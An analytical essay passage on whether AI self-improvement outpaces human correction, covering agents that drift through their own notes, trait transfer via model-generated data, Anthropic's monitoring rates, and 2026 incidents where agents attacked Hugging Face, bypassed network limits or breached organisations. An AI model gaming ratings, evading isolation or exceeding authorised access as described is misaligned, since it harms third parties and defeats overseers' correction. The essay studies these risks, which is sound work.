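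Public data don't yet show the same acceleration. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the best score on it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in late 2025, the line should have steepened. Perhaps only Anthropic sped up, or the gains were mostly in models it hadn't yet released, or METR's index favours the kinds of task that have improved most.

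So far Pope's expectation of a milder rise has held up. A doubling within a year is large for an industry but far smaller than the ratio he attributes to culture. The result is also early, from a period when METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR did see what Anthropic's researchers called "signs of life", and it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months.

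### When the feedback would sustain itself

Faster research doesn't have to lead to ever faster research, because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. A simple model of the kind economists use for technological growth shows which effect wins:

pace of progress = research effort ÷ difficulty

Research effort includes people, computing power and whatever AI adds to them. Suppose a company keeps its staff and chips the same, takes twelve months to double the capability of its models, and finds that each doubling makes the next one 50 per cent harder. The next doubling will take less than twelve months only if the better model speeds up research by more than 50 per cent.

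| Speedup of research from each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 12 months | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 50 per cent | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 70 per cent | 12 months | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.2 |

Growth sustains itself if each improvement speeds up research by at least as much as it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 12 per cent less time than the one before, so in theory an unlimited number would fit into eight and a half years. In practice, something else would stop the process first, such as the time needed to build chips or run experiments.

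Progress can also accelerate when the condition doesn't hold, as long as companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so METR's result doesn't settle whether it holds. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing, and nobody knows how much progress Anthropic would have made with only the chips it had a year earlier.

A very rough comparison suggests that the condition isn't met yet. OpenAI's spending on research computing grew by an estimated 1.8 times from 2024 to 2025, while progress was fairly steady. If research needed that much extra effort each year just to hold its pace, AI alone would have to supply the 1.8-fold annual increase. METR's central figures imply an increase of about 1.6 times, but its range runs from about 1.2 to 2.1, which includes the threshold.

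The comparison combines one company's spending with another's progress, and it doesn't account for faster progress using up easy ideas faster, which raises the threshold. Still, the central estimate is so close to the threshold that it is hard to be confident whether the true value is above or below it.

This threshold differs from the one in Pope's account because automated research would take off once improvements to the learner began to produce the next improvements, even if no learning had been lost before.

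### The work between two releases

Culture comes back into the picture in the weeks between one model and the next. While the weights stay fixed, whatever a company's agents discover can last only in code, notes and records. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each writes 50 tokens a second and the company releases a new model after 60 days (both figures are assumptions), they write

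30,000 × 50 × 86,400 × 60 ≈ 7.8 trillion tokens.

That is about half as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base, and about as many as the updates 6,000 brains make in a twenty-year generation, at Pope's rate of two a second. The true number could be several times lower, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. If they wrote for a quarter of the time, the total would be about 2 trillion tokens.

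If one part in 10,000 were retained, as Pope assumed for culture, about 780 million of the 7.8 trillion tokens would last, enough to fill nearly 6,000 books. A company could store all 7.8 trillion on a few hard drives, but storing them would not count as accumulation if nobody used them.

How often one finding leads to another matters more. Suppose each useful finding prompts agents to try 20 further ideas. If one idea in 25 works and other agents take it up, 100 findings lead to 80 more, then 64, and the series dies out after about 500 findings. If one in 16 does, 100 findings lead to 125, then 156, and the number keeps growing. The agents' work would therefore resemble culture once more than one attempt in 20 produced something that others built on. With 100 attempts per finding, the threshold would be one in 100. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a figure, though it would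 be more informative than the share of code that AI writes.

Even then, the comparison with natural selection would be loose, because a new model is trained on trillions of tokens. If Anthropic kept everything its agents wrote and trained the next model on it, a training set the size of V3-Base's would grow by only about half. By this count, Pope is right that AI development has no gap as large as the human one. But this count gives all text equal weight, and a page about a failed experiment at the edge of current knowledge may be far more useful to a system that does research than a page of old web text.

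People see very little of this work. Reading all 7.8 trillion tokens within the 60 days would take about 800,000 people reading eight hours a day. About 80 people could read one part in 10,000, but someone would first have to pick out the right part. At Anthropic, software checks every action before an agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program goes through the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person each week, or around 430 over 60 days.

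Those checks are meant to catch dangerous conduct, not mistaken conclusions. Engineers and researchers still judge the work itself by reviewing code and deciding which results to pursue, but a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can go in. In a test on past incidents at the company, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That is an improvement, since people had missed all of them. But it also means that one copy of Claude increasingly helps to select what another has written, and the two may share blind spots.

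## Whether correction keeps pace with what AI systems accumulate

An agent that accumulates new skills in its notes might keep the goals its developers gave it, or it might drift from them until someone corrects it. We can't tell which from the growth of its abilities. Developers can correct an AI system much sooner than natural selection could correct humans, but only if they notice that something has gone wrong. AI systems also change much faster than human bodies do.

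### Alignment methods and new capabilities

Pope expects alignment methods to keep working through sudden gains in capability. He considered eight of these methods alongside eleven recent advances in capability. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. The advances include a better rule for how much text to train a model of a given size on, and a way to run models with less precise numbers.

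That makes 88 pairs, and Pope expected no catastrophic interference in any of them. He did expect some smaller problems. For example, developers who gave a model a system for looking up passages might have to adjust the settings that had worked best for training with human feedback. But he thought ordinary engineering could solve such problems, and he pointed out that the inventors of these advances hadn't been trying to stay compatible with alignment methods. His main exception was research into a model's internal workings, which may need new techniques when the model's design changes.

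Pope proposed a simple check of these predictions, in which someone picks a method and an advance at random, combines them, and sees whether the method works less well. The check would be useful, but most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable. A model that runs on less precise numbers, for example, costs less but has no options that its predecessor lacked. Even 88 good results would therefore be weak evidence about the distribution shift that worries Soares.

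Mowshowitz similarly objected that people who fear a sharp left turn also expect alignment methods to work on present systems. He granted that present success is some evidence for the optimists, because failure would have been bad news, but it is weak evidence. Suppose that optimists had given a 99 per cent chance that current methods would work on current models, and pessimists 90 per cent. Someone who thought the two camps equally likely to be right should move from 50 to 52 per cent in favour of the optimists. Pope also hoped that developers could study risky processes on today's systems. Mowshowitz replied that this assumes the lessons will still apply later, which is the point in dispute.

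Pope himself thought that AI systems refining their own training data were riskier than AI systems inventing better training methods, because a model gets its values far more from its data than from its design. He still considered the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He was less sure what would happen in the long run if developers trained each model on the previous model's outputs, since strange feedback loops could move a system away from human values. Agents that write notes for themselves create a similar loop without any training.

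### A designer who went away

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes tells a story about such a loop running unattended. Ev, a demigod, designs human drives and comes back 100,000 years later. She finds ice cream and birth control, people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and people who take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them.

Ev has designed other species, such as wasps and trees, and checks on each after 5,000 generations. When one surprises her, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate or a new competitor. Humans surprise her far more because they produced the new conditions themselves. Byrnes expects she would be even more shocked after another 100,000 years. He therefore rejects Pope's view that the human leap was a single release of learning that had previously gone to waste.

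In the story, Ev designs and tests her creations much as AI developers do, but unlike them she then stops watching. If she had come back every 25 years, she would have had 4,000 chances to notice a change and adjust the next generation's drives. On a visit in 1975, she would have found the contraceptive pill in wide use and could have given the next generation a stronger wish for children.

Byrnes agrees that supervision could make a big difference. He has less faith in tests before release, because a system that keeps learning will meet ideas and options that no test contained. He notes that he has observed many people and is still radically uncertain what humanity will be like in the future. He finds spot checks and other supervision while the system runs more promising, provided people can follow what it is learning. He considers three grounds for optimism and doubts each one.

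People may stay involved at nearly every step, as they do with current models. When a person and an AI system discover a new possibility together, the person can say at once how they feel about it. Byrnes thinks this won't last, because developers will eventually build systems that work things out alone. He also sees a chicken-and-egg problem in plans to have AI systems do alignment research. He guesses that present tools might make researchers 50 per cent more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would need systems capable of autonomous learning, which are the systems the research is supposed to make safe.

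A well-motivated system may also stay well motivated however much it learns. Byrnes attributes this view to Pope and Beren Millidge, who wrote *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he opposes making one. If an AI system absorbs such preferences, they can guide it even where it knows more than its teachers, and it can ask when unsure.

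Byrnes replies that the preferences would have to survive repeated upheavals in the system's ideas. A system working on protein folding would have to look for creative solutions without also finding creative new ways to satisfy its own drives, which is what people did when they invented video games. He thinks this is neither safe by default nor doomed. He also doubts that obedience would be enough, because governments fund dangerous research on viruses when officials want it, and an obedient AI system would help them.

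Finally, developers may do better than Ev, who never made people want to spread their genes, by identifying the intended goal inside a model and building it in directly. Byrnes is doubtful because such a goal would have to hold through unlimited learning without later correction, which has no historical precedent. He says only that such plans aren't completely certain to cause human extinction.

One reader answered that developers give AI systems a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev gave people, and that if capability grows in small steps, they can add whatever is missing with each release. Byrnes replied that today's models haven't yet gone through the transition he has in mind, so their good behaviour can't settle the question. He may be right, but bad results from present systems can still be informative, and so can the way they come about.

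### Agents that drift as they learn

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had found useful. They then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

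Another of their agents dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Ten questions make a small test, but the researchers traced the cause in the agent's logs. The agent had followed a proxy much as Soares's apes did, since high ratings had gone along with good service until it found an easier way to get them.

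Shao and colleagues found a more gradual decline in models that changed their own weights by training on tasks they had set themselves. This gives a developer time to react, whereas the customer-service agent's decline came with hardly any warning. The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

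In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents based on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out harmful requests more often. On a web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 22 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the shares were 38 and 17 per cent, so the increase came from the content of the experience rather than the length of the input.

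The agents learned from the notes how to get things done, but not when to refuse. The agents' caution didn't return by itself, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding records of refusals helped, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

None of this shows that the agents acquired new goals, since the notes may have made a model with the same dispositions more likely to act. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that unsafe responses became much less common when researchers removed the agents' memory. A developer can therefore correct this kind of drift at once by deleting the notes, which nobody can do with a person's memories or a society's customs. However, the agent also loses whatever was useful in the notes.

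How far an agent drifts depends on what its environment rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave a small model mathematics problems to solve by reasoning alone or with a programming tool. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, and the deduction for using the tool was 0.5 units larger than for reasoning alone. The tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

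The researchers trained two versions of the model to use the tool, one by showing it better and worse responses and the other by rewarding it. They then exposed all three versions to easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

| Version of the model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Right answers on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.2 and 24.8 per cent | 54.8 and 50.3 per cent |
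| Trained on better and worse responses | 59.2 and 28.7 per cent | 62.4 and 49.0 per cent |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3 and 17.2 per cent | 59.2 and 45.2 per cent |

The two versions that had learned to use the tool began ahead of the untrained one and finished slightly behind it. Skipping the tool made sense on easy problems, but the habit carried over to problems where it didn't.

In another test, eight copies of a model decided over three rounds whether to collude. In one example, colluders gained 20 per cent if at least four copies took part and lost 20 per cent if fewer did, while copies that stayed out kept what they had. Colluders therefore come out ahead on average only if they succeed more than half the time. When collusion needed four copies, training against it had cut the rate from 76.8 per cent to as little as 35.7 per cent, but early successes then drew in other copies and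 the rate rose again. When collusion needed six or all eight copies, early attempts failed and the rate fell, often almost to zero.

In a third test, a bargaining game, a model trained to keep to its assigned role mostly did so for all six rounds. So experience doesn't always weaken alignment, and can even strengthen it when misconduct fails. But these were small models playing artificial games, and skipping a tool is very different from pursuing an unintended goal.

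*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary office work. It gave an assistant access to a fictional person's mail, calendar, health records and finances. In 48 sequences of tasks, the assistant could first pick up useful habits and then had to handle requests where those habits might do harm. For example, an assistant that had learned to gather every relevant record for a medical appointment might later send too much information to an employer.

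The agents that learned usually completed more tasks than copies that couldn't learn, but they also committed safety failures that the copies avoided. The results show that a useful habit can cause harm later, but not how common such failures are, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the learning agent would fail and its copy would not. The agents' written reasoning also reflected the difference, and by monitoring that reasoning the researchers could prevent unsafe conduct with few false alarms.

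Such monitoring needs a fixed standard. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a test can miss drift even if it records every change an agent makes, because the criterion for accepting changes may have shifted too. If the customer-service agent also chose which notes to keep, it might keep the ones about refunds and count this as an improvement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

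Pope's reassurance about training data depends on lessons mainly affecting behaviour in similar situations. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence, then trained a second model, the student, on what was left. The student came to favour the same animal, although it was trained only on numbers.

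A plausible explanation is that the instruction to love cats also slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to reproduce those numbers can move it towards liking cats too.

The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the student, but not when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the context. One student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent.

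Transfer also seems to need closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested it from an OLMo teacher to an unrelated Qwen student, which chose cats 2.0 per cent of the time before the training and 1.2 per cent after it.

Within these limits, a student can acquire more than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student responded in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none with men's names, although this training data contained neither names nor French. Dubiński and colleagues stress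 that the amount of transfer depends heavily on the set-up, and their students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers.

Developers can't rely on reading the data to catch traits that a teacher model passes to its student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers passed on a liking for dolphins through faithful paraphrases of text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher can pass on some of its misalignment even after a filter has removed its misaligned outputs.

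The paraphrase paper suggests keeping track of which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a possible technical remedy, a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance.

The risk is greatest for a company that starts each model from the last one's weights and trains it on that model's outputs. Pope counted starting again from random weights as a small waste of computing power, but it may keep hidden traits from passing from one model to the next.

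### Faster correction

AI systems can speed up alignment research as well as other research. In a study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they were given. If current systems can do this, at least some alignment research needn't wait for the more dangerous learners in Byrnes's chicken-and-egg objection. But mitigating a failure may not fully fix it, and the automated researchers didn't have to discover the failures themselves.

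The feedback lag includes the time needed to notice a failure, trace its cause and correct it. Suppose a company takes nine days to trace an incident and thirty more to develop a remedy. If automation makes developing the remedy ten times as fast, the total falls from 39 days to 12. Further gains would have to come mostly from noticing and tracing failures faster.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of the actual lag. From 11 to 13 July, agents in one of its evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents had pooled information, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and from press reports by Fortune and Axios.

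| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 38 |
| OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 28 August | 48 |

OpenAI may have begun the pause before announcing it, so 38 days is an upper limit for that step. Its next response seems to have been quicker. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the wider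 pause to incidents over the summer, which would make the lag weeks or months.

OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Natural selection can't hold back a design based on what might happen in a new environment.

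Other failures took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest of those evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

Even three months is very short for natural selection. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack in about a thousandth of a 25-year human generation. The 4,400 years in the lactase example are about 42,000 times as long as the 38 days before OpenAI announced its pause. Pope is right, in terms of calendar time, that AI developers are in a far better position than evolution was.

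But AI systems also do far more in a day than people do. At the rate assumed earlier for Anthropic's 30,000 agents, nine days of work comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens. If agents become ten times as fast and the lag stays at nine days, they will do as much work before anyone corrects them as they now do in ninety days.

The lag also has to be short compared with the time the failure takes to do its harm. The July attack was over within three days, and OpenAI traced it a week later, when correction could only prevent another one. Humanity could survive a long feedback lag because falling birth rates do their harm slowly. Yudkowsky fears a failure so severe that nobody would be left to learn from it, and in that case even a one-day lag would be too long.

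The July attack was also easier to notice than many other failures because its victim had every reason to report it, whereas a customer who gets an undeserved refund doesn't complain. If the customer-service agent finished a conversation every two minutes, it would go from round 50 to round 60 in twenty minutes, and its ratings would be higher than ever. A tester who used only men's names would find nothing wrong with the student model that answers women in French. Dubiński and colleagues worry about models with secret loyalties, which would behave well except when they could quietly promote a particular person or government. Their experiments used artificial stand-ins for such models, so they don't show that a real one exists or that it would pass its loyalty on.

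The human break from fitness would have been just as easy to miss. Parents who had two children and sent them to good schools saw nothing to correct, and neither did the neighbours who copied them. Even if Ev had been watching, she would have noticed the break only by counting births, because people would have reported that life was getting better.
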